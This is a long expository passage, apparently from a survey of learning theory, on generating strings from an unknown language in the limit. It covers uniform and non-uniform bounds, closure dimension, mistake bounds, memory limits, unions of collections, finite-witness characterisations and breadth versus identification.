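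This learner does better in the earlier example where K is the multiples of 4 and the adversary shows only multiples of 12. At step 4, it intersects the positive integers, the even numbers, the multiples of 3 and the multiples of 4, which leaves the multiples of 12. If it outputs the smallest one not yet shown, its answer is 60, which is valid. The algorithm based on critical languages would still output 2.

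The number of different examples this learner needs depends on the target and the list but not on the order of the examples, a stronger guarantee than the first algorithm provides. However, the learner must be able to tell whether an intersection is infinite, and membership queries are not enough for that.

### Generating without remembering the examples

Both algorithms use the entire sample at every step, but Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a learner can generate from every countable collection while seeing only the latest example, with no memory of earlier examples or its own outputs. This result requires changing the game so that the learner outputs an infinite set instead of a single string, and the adversary may show each string only finitely many times.

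Charikar and Pabbaraju's rule gives a short explanation of why this is possible. When the latest example is u_j, the learner applies the rule to the first j candidates, treating u_j as the whole sample. If j is at least z, the learner skips K only when u_j belongs to one of the finite intersections formed from the first z candidates. Together, these intersections contain finitely many strings, so only finitely many strings can lead to an invalid set. Each of them appears as an example finitely many times, so the errors eventually stop.

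Without the limit on repetition, the adversary could show one of the troublesome strings at every second step and make the learner repeat the same error forever. The learner has to output a set because a single string might already have appeared. If it always answered x with y, the adversary could show y before x, and the learner could not tell that y had already appeared.

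## How many examples, and how much computation, does a generator need?

The proof that every countable collection allows generation sets no limit on how long a learner keeps making errors. In the earlier example where K is the multiples of 4, an adversary can make the learner based on critical languages err a million times by showing it a million multiples of 12. Other learners can be guaranteed to stop making errors after a certain number of examples, but that number can be enormous, and the guarantee can require more than membership queries.

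### Three kinds of guarantee

Li, Raman and Tewari (2024), in *Generation through the lens of learning theory*, distinguish three guarantees by what the required number of examples may depend on:

- Uniform generation: one number works for the whole collection. Once the learner has seen that many different examples, all its outputs are valid, whatever the target and the order of examples.
- Non-uniform generation: each language has its own number, which does not depend on the order of examples.
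- Generation in the limit: the number may depend on both the target and the order, as in the original game.

The first two guarantees depend on the number of distinct examples, not the number of steps, because the adversary could repeat one string forever. They also hold even if the adversary never shows all of K. As Li and colleagues point out, a learner that has seen enough examples can therefore treat its own outputs as further examples and keep producing valid strings by itself.

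### Closure dimension

Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that every finite collection allows uniform generation. The learner outputs a new string from the closure, which is the intersection of all the candidates consistent with the sample. This can fail only if the closure is finite. A finite collection has finitely many subcollections, so we can let d be the size of the largest finite intersection of a subcollection, or 0 if there is none. The closure is the intersection of one of these subcollections and contains the sample, so after d + 1 different examples it has more than d strings and must be infinite. It also lies inside K, so every output from then on is valid.

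If a collection contains only the set of all strings and the set of even-length strings, d is 0, because the two languages have infinitely many strings in common. A generator can output unseen even-length strings from the first step and never make a mistake, whichever language is the target. However, no fixed number of examples is always enough for an identifier to determine which language is the target.

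If a group of languages has exactly d strings in common, no learner can guarantee success with fewer than d + 1 examples. The adversary can begin by showing all d shared strings. Any new string the learner then outputs is missing from at least one language in the group, and the adversary can make that language the target. For example, two languages that share exactly 100 strings require 101 examples.

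Li and colleagues extend d to infinite collections and call it the closure dimension, which is the largest number of different examples that can still have a finite closure. They prove that uniform generation is possible exactly when this number is finite. The threshold collection has closure dimension 0, because a single example has an infinite closure. In the collection containing Z and every set made by removing one integer from Z, the closure of any finite sample is the sample itself, so the closure dimension is infinite and no uniform bound exists.

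Uniform generation is also a different problem from prediction, in which the learner sees strings labelled as inside or outside K and must label new ones. Li and colleagues show that neither ability implies the other. The sets with one integer missing are easy to predict, since a learner that always answers "inside" is wrong about at most one integer, but they have no uniform bound for generation. Generation is easy and prediction is hard if each language consists of all the negative integers and some finite set of positive ones. A generator can output negative integers and never err, but a learner cannot infer the labels of some positive integers from the labels of others.

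### A separate bound for each language

Li and colleagues, and independently Charikar and Pabbaraju, proved that every countable collection allows non-uniform generation. In the proof by Li and colleagues, the first n languages on the list form a finite collection, which has a uniform bound. The learner applies closure to an initial part of the list for which it has seen enough examples, and it lengthens that part as more examples arrive. Its outputs are valid once that part includes K.

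One of their collections has a bound on the number of examples needed for each language, but no single bound that works for every language. It divides the positive integers into blocks of increasing size: {1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and so on. Each block forms two languages, one by adding all the even negative integers and the other by adding all the odd ones. The adversary can begin with every member of a block of a million integers, and the learner then has to choose between even and odd with no evidence. But if K's block has d members, any d + 1 different examples from K include a negative integer, which shows whether K contains the even or the odd ones.

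Charikar and Pabbaraju's learner keeps a running intersection and skips any candidate that would make it finite. If K is L_i, the language in position i, the learner's outputs are valid once it has seen max(i, m + 1) different examples. Here m is the size of the largest finite intersection of L_i with some of the languages before it, or 0 if no such intersection is finite. The learner needs i examples to be sure of having reached L_i and, by the earlier argument about finite intersections, m + 1 to be sure of not skipping it. On the list where K, the multiples of 4, is in fourth place, m is 0 and the bound is 4.

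No learner is best for every language. Putting any language first on the list gives it a bound of 1 but may raise the bounds for others. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Pareto-optimal Non-uniform Language Generation*, therefore look for Pareto-optimal bounds, meaning that no learner can improve on the bound for one language without doing worse on another.

The original learner does not achieve this. In one example, L_2 shares 100 integers with each of L_1, L_3 and L_4, and no other two languages overlap. The bounds for L_2, L_3 and L_4 are all 101. Moving L_2 to fourth place leaves its bound at 101 but cuts the bounds for L_3 and L_4 to 2 and 3. The improved learner sorts the list this way, adding one language at a time and moving each new one forward past any language whose value of m is at least as large. For any n chosen in advance, a version of this learner has Pareto-optimal bounds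 on the first n languages.

For some infinite collections, no learner is Pareto-optimal on all the languages. One example is the collection of sets with one integer missing, this time without Z. Charikar and Pabbaraju show that a learner can achieve a set of bounds exactly when, for every number t, infinitely many of the languages have a bound of at least t. Reducing a single bound to 1 never breaks this condition, so every achievable set of bounds can be improved.

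### When membership queries are not enough

Charikar and Pabbaraju's first paper also shows that non-uniform generation needs more computational help than generation in the limit. No single algorithm that uses only membership queries can generate non-uniformly from every pair of languages.

To prove this, they construct two languages, L_0 and L_1, by following what a given algorithm does. Every example goes into both languages. Any other string that the algorithm asks about or outputs goes into only one of them, alternating between the two. There are then two possibilities:

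- The algorithm produces an output at every step. Each output belongs to only one of the two languages, and all the examples so far belong to both. The adversary can wait for as many examples as it likes and then choose the language that lacks the latest output, so no bound holds.
- The algorithm keeps asking queries forever at some step. It never produces an output, so it fails.

To avoid this problem, the algorithm would only need to know whether the two languages have infinitely many strings in common. If they do, it can search for a new common string and will always find one. If they don't, it can wait until an example rules out one language and then generate from the other. Each pair therefore has an algorithm that works, but no single algorithm works for all pairs without this information. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's closure method for finite collections uses only membership queries,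 but it assumes that the learner knows the closure dimension.

### Error rates on random examples

If the examples are drawn at random from a fixed distribution on K, the adversary can no longer withhold an informative string indefinitely. Kalavasis and colleagues proved in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that a learner can then generate from any countable collection with an error probability that falls exponentially with the number of examples.

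The critical-language algorithm is guaranteed to succeed once it has seen every string in a certain finite set. If a string has probability p, the chance that n independent draws all miss it is (1 − p)^n, which falls exponentially as n grows. Because the set is finite, the chance that any of its strings is still missing also falls exponentially.

Suppose again that K is the multiples of 4, and that the learner errs until it sees a multiple of 4 that is not a multiple of 3. If each draw has a 1/10 chance of being such a number, the chance of error drops below 1% after 44 draws. If the chance is 1/1000, this takes about 4,600 draws. The chance of error falls exponentially in both cases, but a learner without access to the distribution cannot calculate how many examples it needs.

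In general, no learner's probability of error can fall faster than exponentially with the number of examples, n. If two languages share only one string, which has probability p, then all n examples are that string with probability p^n, and the learner has to guess which language to generate from. Identification is much harder, because random examples don't guarantee an exponential rate for collections that fail Angluin's condition.

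### How large the bounds can be

A finite bound may still be too large to be useful. *Language Generation in the Limit: Complexity Barriers and Implications for Learning* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2026) studies uniform generation from finite collections, where a generator needs exactly one more example than the number of strings in the largest finite intersection of languages in the collection.

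For context-free languages, no algorithm can compute a sufficient number of examples from the grammars, even for two infinite languages. Such a number exists for every pair, but computing it would solve the halting problem of whether a given program ever stops. Arenas and colleagues show how to turn any program into two grammars such that, if the program stops after t steps, the two languages have exactly 2^t strings in common. Each common string is a complete record of the program's run. One grammar checks half of the steps and the other checks the rest. The separator after each step can be either of two symbols, so there are 2^t versions of the record.

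Suppose an algorithm could compute a number of examples, m, that is sufficient for the two languages. Then the program could not stop after t steps if 2^t were at least m. So running it for about log_2 m steps would show whether it ever stops, which no general method can do.

For regular languages, the bound is computable but can be doubly exponential. Suppose a collection has N languages, each recognised by a finite automaton with at most s states. Running all N automata side by side is equivalent to running one automaton with at most s^N states. If this combined automaton accepts a string of length s^N or more, it must visit some state twice. Repeating the part of the string between the two visits gives infinitely many accepted strings. A finite intersection therefore contains only strings shorter than s^N, and with an alphabet of a symbols there are fewer than a^(s^N) of these. Two 10-state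 automata over a two-symbol alphabet give a bound of 2^100 examples. Arenas and colleagues construct collections that come close to the general bound, so more careful counting would not remove the double exponential.

Simpler languages can also require a huge number of examples. Locally threshold testable languages are regular languages defined by how a string begins and ends and how often certain short substrings occur in it. Arenas and colleagues prove a single-exponential bound for these languages and show that even two of them can require exponentially many examples. For example, one language over the ten symbols 1 to 10 might contain every string in which each odd symbol occurs at most once and each even symbol at least once, while the other reverses the roles of odd and even. Both languages are infinite, and the strings they share are exactly the 3,628,800 orderings of the ten symbols.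 A generator therefore needs 3,628,801 different examples before it can guarantee valid outputs. Arenas and colleagues also prove an exponential lower bound for Angluin's pattern languages, even though a learner can identify those in the limit.

Arenas and colleagues base their conclusion that generation is often infeasible on bounds that concern only when the last error can occur. In the example with ten symbols, every ordering of the symbols is valid in both languages, so the learner can safely output any ordering that the adversary hasn't yet shown. It risks an error only after the adversary has shown all 3,628,800 of them. The learner may therefore make only one error, even though it needs millions of examples before it is guaranteed to make no more.

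### Counting errors

In *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation*, Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold (2026) count the learner's errors. They assume that the adversary never repeats an example. Their learner produces its output before each example rather than after it, which changes the counts by at most one. For a collection of N languages, they show that a learner can keep its errors to at most log_2 N, rounded down, which is 19 for a million languages.

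The learner gives each candidate a weight, which starts at 1, and repeats three actions:

1. Output an unseen string chosen so that the candidates containing it have the largest possible total weight.
2. Look at the next example and set the weight of every candidate that lacks it to 0.
3. Double the weight of every candidate that contains the example but not the output.

K always contains the example, so K's weight never drops to 0. It doubles with each error and is 2^e after e errors.

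The total weight never increases. The learner could have output the example before it appeared, but it chose a string whose candidates had at least as much total weight. So the candidates that contain the output but not the example weigh at least as much as those that contain the example but not the output. Action 2 removes all the weight of the first group, and action 3 adds an amount equal to the weight of the second. The total therefore stays at or below its starting value, N. K's weight cannot exceed the total, so 2^e is at most N, and e is at most log_2 N.

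The proof depends on the rule against repeating examples. Without it, the adversary could reuse an example, which the generator could not have output because it had already appeared, to provoke the same error repeatedly.

This learner can reduce its total number of errors without delaying its last one. If all the remaining candidates share an unseen string, any such string has the largest possible weight, so the learner outputs one, as the closure method would. Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold also show that log_2 N is the best possible bound in terms of N alone. They construct collections in which any output is valid for at most half of the remaining candidates, and the adversary always continues with the other half.

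For an infinite list, the learner gives L_i a starting weight of 1/i² and considers the first 2^t candidates at step t. It then makes at most 3 log_2 i + 0.72 errors when the target is L_i, which is at most 60 errors for the language in position one million.

On infinite lists, however, making few errors can conflict with finishing them early. Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold prove this with strings arranged in columns. L_i contains all of column i and a finite initial part of each earlier column, and these parts grow rapidly from one column to the next. The adversary shows the finite part of column 1, then that of column 2, and so on. When it finishes the part in column k, the learner can do one of two things:

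- It can output another string from column k. This is valid for L_k but is an error for every later language.
- It can output a new string from elsewhere. L_k contains no such string, so if L_k is the target, the learner makes an error long after Charikar and Pabbaraju's bound for L_k.

A learner that keeps to those bounds, even up to a constant factor, must always choose column k. By the time the adversary reaches L_i, the learner has made a number of errors proportional to i. A modified version of Charikar and Pabbaraju's learner makes at most 2(i − 1) errors, which is close to this minimum, and has essentially the same bound on the time of its last error. Which learner is better depends on whether early or late errors do more harm.

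### Limited memory

The memoryless learner described earlier can generate from every countable collection if it outputs sets and the adversary shows each string only finitely many times. Kleinberg, Saberi and colleagues also prove that, without the limit on repetition, a memoryless learner can succeed exactly when each example on its own has an infinite closure. The threshold collection meets this condition, but the collection of sets with one integer missing does not.

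Lack of memory also reduces how much of K a learner can cover. Kleinberg, Saberi and colleagues measure coverage by density, the limiting fraction of K's strings, counted in a fixed order, that are in the output set. If the fraction does not converge, they use the largest value that it keeps approaching. For any collection of k languages, some memoryless learner outputs sets of density at least 1/M infinitely often, where M is the number of ways to choose ⌊(k − 1)/2⌋ objects from k − 1, and for some collections no memoryless learner can do better.

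With five languages, M is 6, and a learner may be limited to 1/6. For example, let K be the positive integers, divided into six classes by their remainder on division by 6. The other four languages, L_1 to L_4, form six pairs. Match each class with a different pair and put its members in both languages of that pair. If the latest example comes from the class matched with L_1 and L_2, the target could be K, L_1 or L_2. All three share only the members of that class, which make up one sixth of K. If the learner output anything else for infinitely many such examples, the adversary could choose a target that made infinitely many of those outputs invalid.

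A learner can improve this guarantee by choosing which examples to keep. Each stored example can rule out one language, so a learner that stores b examples faces a problem with k − b languages. With five languages, storing one example raises the guaranteed density from 1/6 to 1/3, storing two to 1/2, and storing three to 1. Remembering the last W examples does not improve the guarantee, however large W is, because the adversary can put long runs of uninformative examples between the informative ones.

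In *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit*, Flammarion, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) measure memory in bits. They study the collection of all languages over an alphabet of k symbols that an automaton with at most s states can recognise. This collection is finite, so a learner with enough memory can identify K, and they show that a number of bits exponential in s is enough.

A learner can produce nearly all of K with memory that grows only polynomially in s and k. From some step on, it outputs an automaton whose language lies inside K and omits only strings of length at most 2s − 2 (18 symbols when s = 10). The number of omitted strings can be exponential in s, on the order of k^(2s−2).

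The learner stores its current automaton but not the earlier examples. When a new example contradicts the automaton, the learner moves to the next one on a list that puts smaller languages before larger ones, ignoring finite differences. It generates the list as it goes, since storing it all would take too much memory. If the current language lacks infinitely many strings of K, some of them have yet to appear, so the learner will discover its error. If the language lacks only finitely many, they may all have appeared while the learner was considering a different automaton. The learner therefore settles on a language that differs from K by finitely many strings. Two automata with at most s states that differ in this way can disagree only on strings of length 2s − 2 or less, so removing all strings of those lengths from the learner's language leaves a subset of K.

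Covering many more of the short strings would require exponential memory. For any ε > 0, a learner that omits at most k^((1−ε)s) strings needs a number of bits that grows exponentially in εs. The adversary may show a short string once, early on, and never again, so the learner has to remember which of exponentially many short strings it has seen. Flammarion and colleagues prove the bound by encoding an arbitrary long message in the choice of short strings. If a learner omits that few strings, the whole message can be recovered from its memory, so its memory must be at least as large as the message.

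## Is generation possible for every collection?

Generation is not possible for every collection. The theorem for countable collections relies on the target having a finite position in a numbered list, and uncountable collections are too large to list. Collections of languages defined by grammars or computer programs are countable, because there are countably many grammars and programs. But no learner can generate from the collection of all infinite sets of positive integers, which is uncountable and includes sets that no program describes.

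### Staying ahead of the learner

Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues (2025), in *On Union-Closedness of Language Generation*, give a short proof. The adversary first shows 1. At each later step, it shows the number one above the largest number shown or output so far. The target K is the set of all numbers it shows. K is infinite, so it belongs to the collection. Every output is either an example the learner has already seen or a number the adversary never shows, so the learner is wrong at every step.

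For example, take the earlier learner that outputs j + (j − i), where i < j are its two largest examples, and suppose it outputs 2 when it has seen only 1. If the adversary shows 1, 3, 6, 10, 15, …, the learner outputs 2, 5, 9, 14, 20, …, each one less than the next example.

The learner would fail even if it knew that the examples always arrive in increasing order, because the adversary already presents them that way. Guessing at random doesn't help either, because the adversary can make the example at step n so large that the chance of any earlier output reaching it is at most 1/n². These chances add up to less than 0.65 over the infinite game, so with probability 1 the learner produces only finitely many new members of K.

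### Large collections that are easy

Some uncountable collections allow generation. In an example from Li, Raman and Tewari, each language consists of zero, all the negative integers and some set of positive integers. The collection is uncountable because there are uncountably many sets of positive integers. A learner that outputs unseen negative integers still never errs, because all the languages share these infinitely many strings.

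Adding a single language, the set of all positive integers, makes this collection harder. A learner can still generate from it by outputting positive integers until it sees an example that isn't positive, and negative integers after that. But it can no longer have a bound on the number of examples it needs for each language. If it had such a bound for the set of positive integers, it would have to output positive integers after seeing that many positive examples. The adversary could then stay ahead of it as before, for as long as it liked, and later reveal that K also contains the negative integers.

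Li, Raman and Tewari prove that a learner can generate from any union of finitely many collections that each have a uniform bound. For example, suppose each language contains either all the negative integers or all the positive ones, plus any set of integers from the other side. The learner measures how far the examples run without a gap from −1 downwards and from 1 upwards, and outputs an unseen integer from the side with the longer run. If K is the negative integers and the even positive ones, the positive run stays at zero because 1 never appears, while the negative run grows forever. Counting the examples on each side would fail, because the adversary can always show more positive examples than negative ones.

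### Two easy collections with an impossible union

Li, Raman and Tewari also found an infinite sequence of easy collections whose union does not allow generation, and asked whether finitely many could be enough. Hanneke and colleagues showed that two are enough, as did Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang (2025), in *Language Generation in the Limit: Noise, Loss, and Feedback*, working independently. Hanneke and colleagues' simplest pair leaves out zero:

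- Collection A: each language contains all the negative integers and any set of positive integers.
- Collection B: each language contains all but finitely many positive integers, and either no negative integers or those from −1 down to some −i.

One learner can generate from A by outputting unseen negative integers, and another can generate from B by outputting unseen positive integers in increasing order. The learner for B errs only on the finitely many positive integers missing from K. Neither learner needs examples to choose between negative and positive integers.

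Comparing the runs no longer works for the union. If K is {−1, 2, 3, 4, …}, the positive run is stuck at zero, the negative run reaches one, and the learner outputs invalid negative integers forever. To show that every other learner also fails, the adversary alternates between two phases:

1. It shows consecutive positive integers, starting above every positive integer shown or output so far, until the learner outputs an unseen positive integer. The learner must do so eventually. Otherwise the adversary would stay in this phase forever, K would be a language in B, and all of K's unseen members would be positive.
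2. It shows negative integers in order, continuing from where it last stopped, until the learner outputs an unseen negative integer. The learner must do this too. Otherwise K would be a language in A with only finitely many positive integers, all of which the adversary has already shown.

The phases therefore alternate forever. The adversary shows every negative integer, so K is in A. But the unseen positive integer that ends each first phase never appears later, because the adversary always restarts above it. So the learner makes infinitely many errors.

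Suppose a learner always outputs the integer one step further from zero than the furthest example so far with the same sign as the latest one. The adversary shows 1, −1, 3, −2, 5, −3, …, and the learner outputs 2, −2, 4, −3, 6, −4, …. K consists of the negative integers and the odd positive ones, so every second output (2, 4, 6, …) is invalid. The adversary has to keep the negative outputs valid, because if it left them out of K too, K could lack infinitely many integers on both sides of zero and belong to neither collection.

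In classification, by contrast, if learners can classify well with each of two collections, they can also do so with the union, for example by training one predictor for each collection and using labelled examples to choose between them. Boosting, a standard technique in machine learning, combines many weak predictors into a strong one. Hanneke and colleagues point out that no general method of this kind can exist for combining generators. A generator receives only positive examples, which never show that an output was invalid, so there may be no way to tell which of two generators is producing valid outputs.

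This failure requires at least one uncountable collection. If both collections are countable, so is their union, and a learner can merge the two lists and use the usual algorithm. The result also depends on what counts as a new output. *On Generation in Metric Spaces* (2026) studies a version with distances between points, in which even two collections with uniform bounds can have a union that does not allow generation.

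### The finite-witness condition

Li, Raman and Tewari left open exactly which collections allow generation. Li, Han and colleagues answered this in *Characterizing Language Generation in the Limit* (September 2026) with a condition that resembles Angluin's. They assign each language L a finite subset T(L), called its witness. A language L is active for a finite sample S if T(L) ⊆ S ⊆ L, meaning that the sample includes all of L's witness and L contains the whole sample.

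Generation in the limit is possible exactly when witnesses can be assigned so that, for every finite sample that makes at least one language active, infinitely many strings belong to every active language.

The closure method uses every consistent language, whereas this condition uses only the active ones. This helps with the earlier collection of Z and the sets with one integer missing, where the closure never contains a new integer. Let {i + 1} be the witness for the set that lacks i, and let the empty set be the witness for Z. If the sample is {5, 8}, the only active languages are Z, the set without 4 and the set without 7. They share every integer except 4 and 7, so the learner outputs some other unseen integer. If K is the set without 1000, the learner may output 1000 only before it sees 1001.

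The same reasoning shows that the condition is sufficient. K's witness eventually appears, and K is active from then on. The learner outputs an unseen string that all the active languages share, so the string must be in K. Unlike Angluin's tell-tales, the witnesses need not rule out smaller languages, so many languages can stay active forever.

We can show that the condition is necessary by extracting witnesses from any learner that succeeds. Suppose first that the learner's output depends only on which strings it has seen, not on their order. Then each language L has a finite subset T(L) such that whenever the sample contains T(L) and lies inside L, the learner outputs a new string of L. If there were no such subset, the adversary could add strings of L until the learner erred, add the next missing string of L, and repeat this forever.

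These subsets satisfy the condition. Suppose instead that the languages active for some sample had only a finite set C in common. C contains the sample and lies inside each of these languages, so they would all still be active if the sample were C. The learner would then have to output a string that belongs to all of them but not to C, which is impossible because C contains every string they share.

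The remaining difficulty is that a learner may use the order of its examples, so sorting them first can make a working learner fail. Suppose the only language is the set of positive integers, and a learner outputs 0 if its examples have arrived in increasing order with a gap, and the largest example plus one otherwise. This learner always succeeds eventually, because an increasing enumeration of the positive integers has no gaps, and any other enumeration eventually breaks the increasing order, after which the learner always outputs the largest example plus one. But if the adversary shows 1, 3, 2, 5, 4, 7, 6, … and the examples are sorted before the learner sees them, the sorted sample has a gap after every new odd number from 3 on, so the learner outputs 0 infinitely often.

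Li, Han and colleagues instead build a new learner that simulates the old one. Given n examples, it constructs an imaginary sequence of examples in n rounds. In round k, it goes through a fixed list of all finite sequences and picks the first one that:

- extends the current sequence and uses only strings from the sample,
- includes the first k strings of the sample, in a fixed order, and
- makes the old learner output a string outside the sample.

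The new learner answers with the old learner's output after the last round. A string outside the sample may be an error or a member of K that has not yet appeared. Once enough of K has appeared, the early rounds reject the valid strings and follow a fixed series of the old learner's errors. This series is finite, because otherwise it would produce an enumeration of K on which the old learner never stopped making errors. The next round goes past the last error, and every output from that round on is in K.

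For a countable list, the witness for L_i can be the finite set that guarantees that the critical-language algorithm succeeds on L_i, with strings added if it has fewer than i. Then only finitely many languages can be active at once, and the last active language on the list is contained in all the other active ones.

The condition also explains how a union can fail. In collection A, every witness can be empty, because all the languages share the negative integers. In collection B, {5, 6, 7, …} might have the witness {5}. But in the union, if the sample is {5}, this language and A's language {5, −1, −2, −3, …} are both active, and they share only 5. The impossibility proof implies that no other choice of witnesses removes all such conflicts.

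Harder tasks have stricter conditions of the same kind. Languages from a countable collection can be identified exactly when each can be given a finite witness so that no two different languages contain each other's witnesses. Mansouri, Pour and colleagues (2026), in *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation*, study learners that must eventually settle on one infinite set of valid outputs. This is possible exactly when each language can be given a finite witness so that any two languages containing each other's witnesses have the same witness, and all languages with the same witness have infinitely many strings in common.

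The finite-witness condition determines whether a generator exists, but it doesn't provide a way to compute one. Li, Han and colleagues show this with the collection of all sets of non-negative integers whose membership a program can decide and whose share of the first n integers approaches 1 as n grows. This collection is countable, so a generator exists for it. But no single program can generate from every set in it without membership queries, because an adversary can omit the program's outputs from the target sparsely enough that the target still belongs to the collection.

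### How large the witnesses must be

Li, Han and colleagues also classify collections by their separation width, the smallest number d for which some suitable assignment gives every language a witness of at most d strings. If suitable assignments of finite witnesses exist but none of them has a maximum witness size, the width is ω, the first infinite ordinal. If no such assignment exists, they set the width to ω + 1. Generation is therefore possible exactly when the width is at most ω.

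| Width | Example |
|---|---|
| 0 | All the negative integers plus any set of positive ones |
| 1 | Z and the sets with one integer missing |
| Any finite number from 2 up | Certain uncountable collections |
| ω | All languages that contain every negative integer or every positive integer |
| ω + 1 | All infinite sets of positive integers |

Every countable collection has width 0 or 1. The witness for L_i can be any single string of L_i that is not already a witness and is not in any finite intersection of languages from L_1 to L_i. Only finitely many languages can be active at once, because their witnesses are different strings in the finite sample. The witness of the highest-indexed active language belongs to all the active languages, and it was chosen to avoid every finite intersection of languages up to that index, so the intersection of the active languages is infinite.

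For the collection of width ω, again leaving out zero, the rule of comparing runs can supply the witnesses. If K contains every negative integer and m is the smallest positive integer it lacks, its witness is {−1, …, −m}. If K contains every positive integer and −n is the negative integer closest to zero that it lacks, its witness is {1, …, n}. Two languages of opposite types can't both be active, because that would require both m > n and n > m. The language that contains every positive and negative integer has an empty witness.

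A counting argument shows why some collections need larger witnesses. Consider k types of language that contain every negative integer but are each missing a different number from 1 to k, and k types that mirror them. Beyond these first k numbers, the incomplete side can contain anything. Li, Han and colleagues show that, for suitably chosen languages of each type, separating any of the k² pairs of opposite types requires a witness string from the first k numbers on one side. Each such string separates only one pair. If each witness has at most q strings, the witnesses for all 2k types can separate at most 2kq pairs, so q must be at least k/2. For k = 3, there are nine pairs, so at least one witness needs two or more strings. The width-ω collection contains these examples for every k, so no finite limit on witness size is enough.

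The width does not bound the number of examples a learner needs, because the adversary can delay even a one-string witness for as long as it likes. But the hierarchy does show why generation in the limit has no simple measure like the closure dimension. If a collection has infinite closure dimension, so does some countable part of it. No measure with that property can be infinite exactly when generation in the limit is impossible, because generation in the limit is possible for every countable collection. The closures of individual samples don't determine whether generation is possible either. The closure of every finite sample is the sample itself both for the collection of all infinite sets of positive integers and for the countable collection of sets that lack only finitely many positive integers, but a learner can generate only from the second.

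## Must a generator that makes no errors leave out part of the language?

For most infinite collections, a generator that makes no errors must leave out part of the language. In an earlier example, the critical-language algorithm produced only powers of two although every positive integer was valid, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan asked whether a better algorithm could avoid such omissions. A generator can eventually produce every unseen string of K and nothing else only if the collection allows identification. Letting the generator miss a finite number of strings helps with some collections, but not with the regular languages.

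### Exact and approximate breadth

To study how much of K a generator could produce, we need the version of the game in which the learner outputs a set of strings, G_t, at each step. Kalavasis and colleagues use two main standards for this set:

- Exact breadth: G_t contains every string of K outside the sample, and nothing else.
- Approximate breadth: G_t lies inside K and lacks at most finitely many strings of K.

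A generator achieves either standard in the limit if, for every target and every enumeration, it meets the standard at every step from some point on.

Suppose K is the threshold set L_3 and the sample is 7, 5, 9 and 3. The set {4, 6, 8, 10, 11, 12, …} has exact breadth. The set {1000, 1001, 1002, …} has approximate breadth, because it lacks only the 997 integers from 3 to 999. The set of even numbers from 10 up has neither kind of breadth, because it leaves out infinitely many odd numbers. If K were Z, all three sets would fail both standards, because they contain no negative integers.

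A learner that can identify K can also generate with exact breadth by outputting every string in its guessed language except those in the sample. It is harder to determine whether exact breadth requires identification.

### Using a generator to identify K

In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis and colleagues proved that it must when the collection of languages fails Angluin's condition and a computer can check whether a given string is one of the generator's possible outputs. They showed how to turn any such generator with exact breadth into an identifier, and no identifier exists for a collection that fails the condition.

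A generator can help an identifier that knows which strings the generator cannot produce. Once the generator has exact breadth, any string in neither G_t nor the sample must lie outside K. This gives the identifier negative examples, which the adversary never provides. The generator's outputs are less useful because they are strings from K, and the adversary will eventually show all of those.

The critical languages give the simplest version of the argument. From some step on, K is critical, and the critical languages form a chain in which each contains the next:

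C_1 ⊇ C_2 ⊇ … ⊇ K ⊇ …

The examples alone don't show where K is in this chain. Suppose the learner picks the last language in the chain, among the first t candidates, that contains both G_t and the sample. Once the generator has exact breadth, G_t and the sample together make up K, so K qualifies. Any later language that qualifies must contain all of K, and it also lies inside K, so it equals K.

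For example, suppose K is the even numbers from the earlier list of five languages, and the sample is 8, 16, 24, 32 and 40. The chain is the positive integers, then the even numbers, then the multiples of 4, then the multiples of 8. A generator with exact breadth could output 2, which is not a multiple of 4, so the last language in the chain that contains all its outputs is the even numbers.

This version requires the learner to test whether one infinite set contains another. The full proof only requires it to check whether the generator can produce a particular string. At step t, the learner goes through the first t possible strings and labels each one "inside" if it belongs to G_t or the sample, and "outside" otherwise. It then guesses the first candidate that agrees with all t labels. Early labels may be wrong, but the learner replaces them all at every step. Once the generator has exact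 breadth, every label is correct, and this is the procedure that identifies every countable collection from labelled examples. (Real negative examples would make exact breadth possible for every countable collection.)

In the threshold collection, such a learner would recognise L_3 because the generator could produce 3 but not 2, and it would recognise Z because the generator could produce every unseen integer. Gold's adversary shows that no learner can do this.

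### Which generators a computer can check

For some generators, no computer can decide which strings are possible outputs. Suppose a generator picks a random positive integer i and a random number of steps n. It runs program number i for n steps, then outputs i if the program has stopped and 0 otherwise. The generator can output i exactly when program i eventually stops, so a method for deciding which outputs are possible would solve the halting problem.

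If a generator writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the computation of each token is certain to finish, a computer can always check whether the generator can produce a given text. The computer checks whether the generator can write the first token, then whether it can write the second token after the first, and so on to the end of the text. A computation that is certain to finish can use only a limited number of random bits, so the computer can try all their possible values.

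Language models generate text in this way. Kalavasis and colleagues point out that their result also covers a model that consults a code interpreter or another model, since the computation of each token can include those systems. The theorem requires only that a checking procedure exist, so the learner doesn't need to have one in practice.

### The uniqueness criterion

In *On Characterizations for Language Generation*, Kalavasis and colleagues removed the restriction on generators. They proved that a countable collection has a generator with exact breadth in the limit if and only if the collection satisfies Angluin's condition. If the collection fails the condition, no such generator exists, even among generators that no computer could run.

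The proof relies on what Kalavasis and colleagues call the uniqueness criterion. A property of generators satisfies it if no generator can have the property for two different languages in the collection at the same step. Exact breadth satisfies this criterion, so a generator that has exact breadth for a language is in effect guessing that the language is K, and Gold's adversary can respond as it would to an identifier's guess. In the threshold collection, the adversary works through the same stages as before, but each stage now ends when the generator has exact breadth for the current threshold set and therefore lacks it for Z. If a stage never ends, the generator has failed on that threshold set. If every stage ends, the target is Z, and the generator has failed infinitely often. In any other collection that fails Angluin's condition, a language without a tell-tale replaces Z, and smaller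 candidates that contain the sample replace the threshold sets.

The theorem still allows a generator to succeed on some targets and at some steps. A generator that outputs all unseen integers above the smallest example has exact breadth in the limit for every threshold set, and fails only for Z. Another generator could follow the earlier identifier that guesses Z until three examples in a row leave the minimum unchanged. Against the adversary in that example, it would have exact breadth for Z at three steps out of four and would leave out infinitely many negative integers at the fourth.

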